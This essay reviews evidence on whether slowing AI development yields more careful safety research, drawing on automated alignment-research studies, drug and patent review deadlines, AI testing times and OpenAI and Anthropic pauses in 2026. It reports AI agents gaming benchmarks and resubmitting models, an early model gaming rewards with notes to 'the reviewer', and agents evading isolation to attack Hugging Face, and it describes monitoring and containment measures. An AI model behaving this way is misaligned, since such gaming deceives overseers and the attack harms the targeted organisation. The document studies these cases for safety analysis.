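Another reader objected that Soares had taken his examples from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering is much easier to divide up, as rapid technical progress in wartime suggests. A defender of Soares answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it. He expected that many engineers could work on it at once after somebody invents the framework.

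Better tools can also reduce the amount of serial time a problem needs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers improving a robot factory. They need several rounds of finding, installing and testing a change, and extra staff can't remove those rounds. But an accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Epoch AI calls such tools "parallelization technology" and counts teams of AI agents among them. A safety laboratory with better tools might therefore do a year's work in six months, without any slowdown in AI development.

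### Waiting for better models

An example from interpretability research gives some support to Amodei's view that researchers could learn too little from the models of 2023. A reader of Soares's note pointed out that researchers can interpret most of the pattern detectors inside large networks trained on photographs, but can't make sense of those inside much smaller, less capable networks trained on handwritten digits.

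The main historical evidence comes from the years before 2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. An opponent of a pause, writing in the 2023 online debate, treated those years as a natural pause in alignment research. Capabilities kept advancing, but researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy on LessWrong and ran small experiments in reinforcement learning. On this account, the theory did very little to help align powerful AI and may have spread misleading ideas. The opponent argued that a new pause would bring another "winter", in which plausible speculation becomes orthodoxy because no experiment can refute it.

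Some of the evidence for this account is shaky. One of its examples of failure was Stuart Russell's research on "assistance games", in which an AI system has to learn what a person wants while helping them. The essay cited two researchers as evidence that the field now considers this work mostly irrelevant. One agreed, with moderate confidence. The other said he didn't hold that view and that he and his colleagues had applied modern methods to these games.

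The essay's main example of success, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has a longer history than the essay suggests. In this method, people compare a model's outputs and training favours the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method in 2017, after trying it on Atari games and simulated robots. The technique came from small experiments during the supposed pause, and its usefulness became clear later, when it was applied to language models.

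The years before 2020 also differ from any pause people now propose. The field was much smaller, and nobody knew which kind of AI would matter. One participant in the debate accepted that the old research had helped less but argued that the reason no longer applied. Most people now expect advanced AI to come from deep learning, the method behind today's models, so findings about those models are more likely to apply to advanced AI.

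A supporter of a pause thought GPT-4 alone could keep researchers busy for about five years, with material for hundreds of doctoral theses. The essay's writer replied that they expected considerably worse research, not literally a return to pure theory. The history doesn't test this much weaker claim, because the early years suggest that alignment research goes slowly without any relevant model but show little about how it goes without the next model.

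### Early years and late years

If better models make research more productive, a year of delay is worth more late in AI development than early. One forum commenter used a factor of two for the difference, and guessed that most safety work so far had been at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe. Another thought an extra year with advanced models might be worth ten ordinary years. A third preferred one year of recent progress to ten years of research from before 2018. None of the commenters offered data for these opinions.

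The choice between two and ten matters a great deal, because a capability overhang may let developers make up part of an early delay later. Suppose a one-year delay now shortens the later, more valuable period by a fraction *f* of a year, and each late year is worth *v* early ones. The delay is then worth

1 − *fv*

early years. The commenter who used a factor of two guessed that *f* was about a half. With those numbers the delay gains nothing. If a late year is worth ten early ones, an early delay loses the equivalent of four.

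The figure of one half is also a guess. Another commenter replied that a preliminary, unpublished look at data on AI and other technologies found no sign that large advances slow later progress. If slowing progress also has no effect on later progress, *f* is zero and an early delay keeps its full value, regardless of how much a late year is worth.

The value of an early year relative to a late one also varies by project. In the example with four three-month steps, suppose only the last step needs a model that doesn't exist yet. The first nine months of work before that model arrives are as valuable as the three months after it, because the project needs all twelve. A tenth month before it arrives adds nothing. An early pause is therefore useful when researchers have a backlog of questions that existing models can answer, and a late pause is useful when they have run out of those questions.

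### AI systems that do safety research

Most of these arguments assume that people do the research, but by 2026 AI systems could do some of it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that corrects safety failures such as political bias with little human help.

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a more open problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

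That is an impressive amount of work for five days, but the result didn't generalize well. When the team tried one of the best methods on a commercial Claude model, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer was often the correct one. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can't exploit.

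A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave Claude agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models. For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score, and shared the result with the others. The agents couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

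Three to five benchmarks (standard tests) measured each failure. On each benchmark, the share of the safety gap that a method closed was

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 would have closed half the gap. The overall result was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when improvement is uneven. For example, shares of 90, 90 and 10 percent average 63 percent but have a geometric mean of 43 percent. A separate check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap.

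| Failure | What the model does | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it has internally marked as false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
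| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

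For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented the ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

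Chen and colleagues are right not to call this a direct comparison. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the people submitted an idea and never learned how it had done. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which a second attempt might have fixed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error of about 5 points, the best would look some 13 points better than it was. There were about four human ideas for each failure, and the best of four would look only about 5 points better. The researchers also point out that people at leading laboratories might have had more time and better resources to develop strong ideas.

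Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average and human researchers closed 20 percent. These averages aren't like for like, because the agents' average covers only the best method from each of several runs, while the human average covers every idea. The agents' best method performed only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

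In another test, the agents did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a human idea. Every run began with a survey of human research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

Another test was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. These figures cover only the ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

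### What the agents can't speed up

These agents could try so many methods because each experiment took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works alone for days, and to take many long runs to observe reliably. If each experiment took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks for 150 experiments. A company with enough computing power could run all 150 in one week, but then no agent could learn from another's results. In the sycophancy experiments, agents closed 23 percent of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17 percent when they could not. The team ran each version only once, so this only hints that the order of the work matters.

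Other safety questions have no benchmark. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that agents will make undetected systematic errors on tasks that people can't easily judge. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. Three checks that each miss a flaw 10 percent of the time will all miss it once in a thousand cases if they are independent, but once in ten if they share the same blind spot. A company could therefore collect a lot of reassuring research and be far too confident in it.

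Chen and colleagues found that agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from those attempts. An agent that was "scheming", or hiding aims of its own, could do more damage. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated researchers to improve the methods for detecting scheming, which would help only if people could trust that research.

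People also have to read the results. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the research organization Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read through them often formed wrong impressions. More agents would make this problem worse, while a pause would at least give people time to read the existing results.

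### Does automation make a pause more useful or less necessary?

AI agents that speed up safety research can make a pause both more productive and less necessary. Suppose the safety work would take people 36 months and the dangerous model is 12 months away. If agents triple the speed of the research, a month of pause achieves as much as three months did before. But the work also takes only 12 months, so researchers may finish without a pause. That depends on whether the same AI systems bring the dangerous model closer.

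| What AI makes three times faster | Safety work takes | Dangerous model arrives in | Pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Safety work only | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| Safety and capabilities | 12 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Both, except for 12 months of serial safety work | 20 months | 4 months | 16 months |

Automation removes the need for a pause only where it speeds up safety work alone. In the last case, the 12 serial months might consist of long experiments and people working out what to measure. As everything else gets faster, this work takes up a larger share of the remaining time. Agents also need computing power, so a rule reserving some of it for safety would now support automated researchers as well as experiments.

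Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether AI models can help alignment researchers as much as they already help develop their successors. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. If they are right, automation will leave a gap between alignment and capabilities that only slower capabilities development can close.

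Nobody in this debate has measured how fast safety research progresses from year to year. The forum estimates are guesses, Bostrom's rates are assumptions, and the agent studies track improvement over only hours or days on fixed tests. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Capabilities, by contrast, have a rough common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chen and colleagues put Sonnet 5 at 156 on this index and the early Opus 4.8 at 158.

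Researchers may be able to measure part of the effect of extra time. In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models in which researchers had planted hidden behaviours, to judge progress in finding such behaviours. If auditors tried each year's methods on the same 56 models, they would learn how fast this one skill was improving. They would also have to work out how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from better AI assistants, since a pause in capabilities would hold back the assistants but not necessarily the methods.

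## Do testers and reviewers decide better with more time?

Reviewers have to approve or reject by a deadline, whereas safety researchers can keep working until a result is solid. Reviewers' mistakes can show up years later, when an approved drug harms patients or a foreign patent office rejects an invention they accepted. This makes review useful for studying whether more time leads to more careful decisions, and drug and patent offices have much longer records than AI testers do.

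### Drug approvals just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed new drugs without time limits. Then Congress, the agency and the drug industry agreed that companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the reviewers would work to deadlines. The deadlines are now six months for the most urgent drugs and ten months for most others.

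In 2008, *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14 percent later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on a US drug label, compared with 3 percent of the rest. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, but said the FDA's own records had gaps too, and put his raw data online. The corrected rates were 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline and 5 percent of the other 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

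That's still a threefold difference, but it rests on about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 had run into trouble for reasons unrelated to the deadline, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard. Doubtful drugs may also take longer to review, so more of them are still waiting when the deadline comes.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used a longer sample and again found that approvals pile up before deadlines and that these approvals have more safety problems. To look for an explanation, they also studied FDA advisory committee meetings. Besides approving or rejecting a drug, a reviewer settles the dose, the warnings and the plan for managing risks. The committee data suggest that this work, which comes late in the review, gets cut short. An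 agency might accept that because people notice a missed deadline immediately and it can threaten the agency's funding, while a bad approval comes to light slowly or never.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then reran the analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*, using what they considered clean data and extra control variables. They found the relationship "neither robust nor statistically significant." Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the answer, but Carpenter was also defending his own work. The two teams couldn't agree on which drugs received a warning, so the result is suggestive at best.

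A deadline can also only do harm if it makes people finish sooner than they otherwise would. Carpenter and colleagues imagine a dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes grading a paper. Professors who never took more than 15 minutes would grade as before.

### The December surge

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of this dispute by studying deadlines that no law imposes. They collected 3,312 drug approvals from the United States and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly. The FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September, so an official quota would have produced a surge in that month instead.

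The same pattern appears before holidays. Approvals rise in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in other countries, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. Reviewers everywhere seem to like finishing pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December later receive about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The European estimate is fairly precise, but the US estimate is only borderline significant. In the United States, each December drug receives about 10 percent more reports when December's share of the year's approvals is 9 percentage points larger.

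Counts of reports are a crude measure, because a popular drug collects more of them than a dangerous drug that hardly anybody takes, but controlling for market size in the US data didn't change the result. Cohen and colleagues also found no sign that reviewers save the hardest cases for December, since December drugs are no more novel than others and have not been under review for longer. Companies don't seem to be timing their worst applications for a lax month either, since drugs that were due for a decision in December do no worse. However, Cohen and colleagues infer the haste from the time of year, without having observed the reviews or knowing how many hours anyone spent on a file.

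They also estimate the harm. About 77 drugs a year win approval in December in the United States and the European Union, and a drug approved in another month collects about 1,200 reports. If each December drug collects 20 percent more, that adds roughly 18,500 reports, of which 7.6 percent would be deaths, or about 1,400 a year. Other assumptions give up to 9,000 deaths a year. These figures assume that haste caused the extra reports and that the suspected drug caused the deaths, so they are best read as an indication of scale.

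Even if the figures are right, they don't settle whether more careful decisions lead to better outcomes. Cohen and colleagues couldn't observe the patients helped by the drugs approved in December. If regulators are usually too cautious, rushed approvals in December might do more good than harm. But that would be a reason to relax standards all year, not just in the week before a holiday.

One remedy they suggest is a "holding tank", in which a drug that passes in the year-end rush gets one more review in early January before it goes on sale. This adds a few weeks for a specific check, and would cause much less delay overall than slowing every review.

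### Nineteen hours for a patent

The evidence from patents is cleaner, because the US Patent Office uses a rule to set how many hours examiners get and assigns applications to them more or less at random. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, studied more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. An applicant may wait several years for a decision, but the examiner spends an average of only nineteen hours on the application.

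The time a patent examiner gets for each application depends on the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts it by 10 to 15 percent. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their careers and found that as the time allowed fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer objections that an invention was obvious. Those objections take a lot of work because the examiner has to piece together several older documents.

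Hurried patent examiners are more likely to grant applications because applications are legally presumed valid. An examiner who runs out of time without finding a reason to refuse an application must grant it. If applications were presumed invalid, hurried examiners would probably reject too many good inventions.

Frakes and Wasserman found that after a promotion cut an examiner's time per application, the patents that examiner granted were less likely to succeed when the same inventors applied to the European and Japanese patent offices. Those offices have similar standards and spend more on each application. The comparison was needed because senior examiners might grant more patents just by wasting less time on weak objections, which wouldn't make their decisions worse.

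The main threat to this inference is that promotion also changes other things, such as confidence or how closely a supervisor checks the work. Some promotions and pay rises don't change the time allowance, which helps isolate the effect of time. A second study, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), looked at drug patents, particularly "secondary" ones on features such as how a patient takes the drug. Drug companies use secondary patents to delay cheaper generic versions.

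After a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. The share didn't fall for patents on active ingredients, which are easier to check because chemical structures are easy to search for. The fall was larger when the examiner couldn't have seen the European office's search report. A shortage of time would produce this pattern, but it's hard to see why overconfidence or loose supervision would. In February 2010 the examiners' office also gave all of them two more hours per application, without promoting them, and the quality of secondary patents rose. There was no comparison group without the extra hours, so something else that happened in 2010 could be responsible, but the rise fits the other results.

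The amounts of time are small. A drug-patent examiner gets nearly 25 hours to review an application at one grade and under 18 three promotions later, so each promotion removes a little over two hours. An applicant who waits years would not notice a two-hour delay.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50 percent more time for secondary drug patents would save more in legal costs than it would add in wages. They also estimate that one year of such reviews would bring generic drugs to market a combined 16.9 years earlier. That would be a large gain for patients, but drug companies would also expect to earn less from new medicines and might develop fewer of them. More time would make patent decisions more accurate, but Frakes and Wasserman leave open whether the loss of new medicines would outweigh the gain from earlier generics.

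### A rival as the deadline

AI companies mostly set their own release dates, taking into account what their competitors are about to do. Scientists racing to publish are in a similar position. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied researchers who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. Each entry has objective quality scores, such as the level of detail in the experimental data, so the quality of the work can be measured separately from the importance of the protein. This is rarely possible in science.

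Hill and Stein measured a protein's potential by predicting its citations from what scientists knew before they started. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile with those at the 10th. Those at the 90th percentile were 4 percentage points (60 percent) more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished their structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, that is a drop from the middle to the bottom quarter.

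Difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain why the structures of important proteins were of lower quality. Controlling for it made little difference to Hill and Stein's results, and they also had a better test, which was to compare other researchers with some publicly funded groups whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should have fallen with importance just as much for these groups, but it fell less. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers also said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a project they believed to be very competitive.

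Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but this usually takes a new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such repairs since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Still, a poor protein structure in a database does little damage before someone improves it.

### Fast teams that do better

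Studies of companies often find that fast decisions are also good. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examined eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when the industry was changing very quickly. Eisenhardt's research group interviewed every member of each top management team and reconstructed one or two major decisions per firm, such as whether to develop a new product. Four firms decided within about four months, while the other four took between six and eighteen months.

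Eisenhardt found that fast teams considered more alternatives and used more information than slower ones, especially up-to-date figures on their own operations and their competitors. This contradicted the usual theory that fast teams save time by looking at less information and fewer options. The fast teams also took advice from experienced colleagues, and their firms performed better.

Eisenhardt studied only eight firms and drew her propositions from the same cases that support them. Healthy firms may also find it easier to decide quickly, because they have better data and fewer quarrels. Her study shows that speed and thoroughness can go together, which refutes a simple trade-off, but it can't show how often they do.

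One of the slow firms, which she calls Alpha, took a year to decide about an IBM-compatible computer, three times as long as the slowest of the four fast firms. A vice-president recalled that there was "no particular dedicated time" for the decision. Despite the extra time, the chief executive finally decided alone, just before the annual planning conference.

There is much more data on software. DORA, a research programme now run by Google, has surveyed software teams for over a decade. It measures speed by how often a team releases changes and how long a change takes to reach users. It measures stability by how many releases cause a failure and how quickly the team recovers. For most of that time, DORA has found that faster teams are also more stable.

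The 2024 *Accelerate State of DevOps Report* found that the fastest group of software teams had failures in 5 percent of releases and the slowest group in 40 percent. Failure rates did not rise steadily between them, since the second-fastest group had failures in 20 percent of releases and the third-fastest in 10 percent. The figures come from a survey in which people described their own teams, and good management and automated tests may explain why some teams are both fast and stable.

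Part of the pattern may also come from how DORA counts failures. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a month, each with a 2 percent chance of a fault. If it releases them separately, 2 percent of its releases fail on average, but if it releases all 20 together, the monthly release fails about 33 percent of the time. The expected number of faults is the same either way, although faults are easier to find with separate releases because only one thing has changed each time.

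AI coding tools have weakened the link between speed and stability. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25 percent increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in delivery speed and a 7.2 percent fall in stability. DORA suggested that this was because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code, so teams release bigger changes. The 2025 edition, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, found that teams that used more AI were faster but still less stable. They had learned to produce and ship code more quickly but had not improved their checking as much.

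### Checking and waiting

These results conflict less once time spent waiting is separated from time spent checking. A patent applicant waits several years, but the examiner spends only nineteen hours on the application. If the office shortened the queue by a year, the examiner would still have nineteen hours and the decision should be no worse. Cutting two hours from the examination would make the decision worse, and the applicant wouldn't notice the change. Most of Alpha's year was spent waiting. The fast firms seem to have reduced the waiting without reducing the checking, while the racing scientists in Hill and Stein's study did less checking.

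A company's announcement that it will release a model six weeks later is therefore little evidence of how careful it is being. The delay could matter a great deal if testers get the six weeks, given the difference two hours make to a patent review, but it won't matter if the model sits on a server while the same people work on its successor.

How soon errors show up also matters. A software team that releases a bad change may hear from users within minutes and can undo it within the hour, so it can leave some mistakes to be found after release. A drug's side effects may take years to appear, and by then many people have taken it. AI models have both kinds of error. Users find ways around a chatbot's restrictions within days, and the company can adjust or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But it can't take back a model that people have downloaded, or undo an attack the model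 has already helped with. The findings from Eisenhardt and DORA apply better to the first kind of error, and those from the drug studies to the second.

Drug and patent reviewers rush to approve partly because people rarely see the harm that a rejection prevents. Thalidomide is a famous exception, because it injured children in other countries while the FDA held it back. AI companies have the same incentive to approve, and they also earn money from the release. If a company can release a model unless its testers object, a tester who runs out of time is in much the same position as a patent examiner who has found no reason to refuse.

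### How long companies test AI models

In April 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* in the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups were getting days to test OpenAI's latest models, down from months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that testing had revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

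Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose testers find the remaining problems at a steady rate, so that the share they have found after *t* weeks is

1 − *e*^(−*kt*).

| Half the problems found in | After 1 week | After 3 weeks | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 16% | 41% | 99% |
| Half a week, with automated tests | 75% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

If automation had made testing eight times faster, three weeks would be about as good as six months used to be, but one week would not. The formula also assumes that automation speeds up the search for every kind of problem. A computer can easily run a known test thousands of times, which helps testers catch rare behaviour. They need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing something that happens once in a thousand. But somebody has to think of the test first, and nobody may have thought to look for the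 capabilities that took two months to find in GPT-4.

The outside testers have been open about their limits. In late 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, two government bodies, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They called their findings preliminary, because they had worked for a limited period with finite resources and more of either might have widened the conclusions. (The British body is now the AI Security Institute.)

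METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had access to early versions of o3 and o4-mini for three weeks. In *Details about METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (2025), it called this a relatively short time and expected that more effort would have improved the models' performance. Hurried testers tend to underestimate what a model can do, which is the more dangerous mistake, just as hurried patent examiners tend to grant patents they should reject.

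That August, METR had about four weeks to test GPT-5. The extra week was a small gain compared with the improvement in access. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it had made the model, though OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report. Reading the reasoning could save METR many weeks of guessing from the outside, much as a European search report helps an American patent examiner.

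Some testers had less than a week with o3. By the autumn of 2026, companies were holding back some finished models for much longer. Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June, and OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It's less clear how much of the extra time was used for checking, or given to people outside the companies. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project was still proposing that outside assessors get the same access as employees.

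More testing also carries a risk that drug and patent reviewers don't face, because an AI model can cause harm while it is being tested. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. Extra weeks of testing a model like that are safe only if the test environment contains it, so testers may have to spend some of the time building a better environment before the tests begin.

Bostrom's model of testing assumes that each test is equally informative, but the patent studies suggest that how much a test reveals depends on how many hours the testers get. Companies could measure this effect for AI by publishing when testers found each serious problem. If testers found the last one in the second week of an eight-week test, the other six weeks added little. If they were still finding problems in the eighth week, they needed more time.

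## What OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work more than once in 2026 because of safety problems, and later published accounts of how they used the time. These pauses are the most direct evidence on whether slower AI development leads to more care. They were short, and both companies continued other work throughout. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that neither company was actually stopping.

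Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have an obvious interest in looking responsible. It also lacks a comparison, because nobody knows what either company would have found if it had continued at full speed.

| Company and time | What stopped | For how long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to RL environments | About a month | Each repaired environment had to pass a new review |
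| Anthropic, from April | Most new product features | Until about early summer | Each team had to meet set criteria |
| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks or less, longer for some environments | New monitoring and isolation |
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
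| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | The known gap closed, and further attempts to break out |

### Anthropic's repairs in the spring

Anthropic's first problem was with its training tasks. In February it noticed that an early Mythos model was learning to game its rewards. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and added many disclaimers to score better for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version.

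By spring, employees were creating environments faster than anyone could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspect ones, but a person had to judge each flag. Anthropic also discovered that in a fraction of its runs it had accidentally trained models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. The company tries hard to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

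In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, though it does not describe halting training. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and the people who had built each environment tested and repaired it. They flagged over 10 percent of the environments for faults ranging from rewards a model could win by cheating to tasks that didn't work, and restored them only after fixing them.

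People used the month to look for faults, but the 10 percent has no baseline. Anthropic's monitors were already flagging environments before the freeze, and some of these faults may have been awaiting review by then.

Suppose staff create 100 environments a week and reviewers can check 80. After 16 weeks, 320 environments are waiting for review. A four-week freeze on new environments lets the reviewers clear them all, but if nothing else changes, the backlog reaches 320 again after another 16 weeks. If the company uses the freeze to build a process that can check 110 a week, the backlog doesn't return. Most of the lasting benefit therefore comes from the new process. Engineers might have built it without a freeze, but they would have been writing new rules while their colleagues kept adding environments that followed the old ones.

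Extra time also didn't help when reviewers made mistakes. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer than necessary.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a security effort that began in early April, when it judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It described the move in a post about its response to the July incidents, but the effort began before them. Some researchers also left pretraining or RL temporarily to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

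Exit criteria discourage a team from wasting its extra time, because a team that did nothing would stay paused. However, Anthropic wrote the criteria and judged whether teams had met them, and it published a list of improvements but not the criteria. One improvement was to block all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

Despite this large effort, Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those that ran on other organizations' systems, where its next incidents happened.

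### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR investigated the attack with the non-profit Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that 700 of them joined the attack (METR, 2026). OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved and cut off its researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

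OpenAI also immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the affected work case by case. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company later stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It held back its largest planned RL run for longer and tested its safeguards on smaller runs in the meantime.

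OpenAI had another reason to pause besides the attack. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its own risk policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the policy required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the pause came after the incident and served to harden the company's training systems.

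Both causes could be real, but a rule written in advance, unlike an incident, can start a pause before anyone is hurt. OpenAI had both within a few weeks, so its pause doesn't show whether the rule would have been enough without the incident.

OpenAI used the pause to isolate risky work from the internet and its other systems, and to extend its monitoring. Previously, it had mainly monitored employees' use of its most advanced models and the largest reinforcement learning (RL) runs, so some runs with access to tools went unmonitored. The new system covers all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. Simple detectors check every token (a word or part of one) that a model produces and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events.

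OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running it. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. In the most serious cases, staff should then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

These changes are sizeable and specific, and OpenAI says they caused great cost and delay to its research. It moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, so for a while its pause was something like a differential slowdown. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, once it judged that the new requirements were in place, but still held back some smaller experimental runs.

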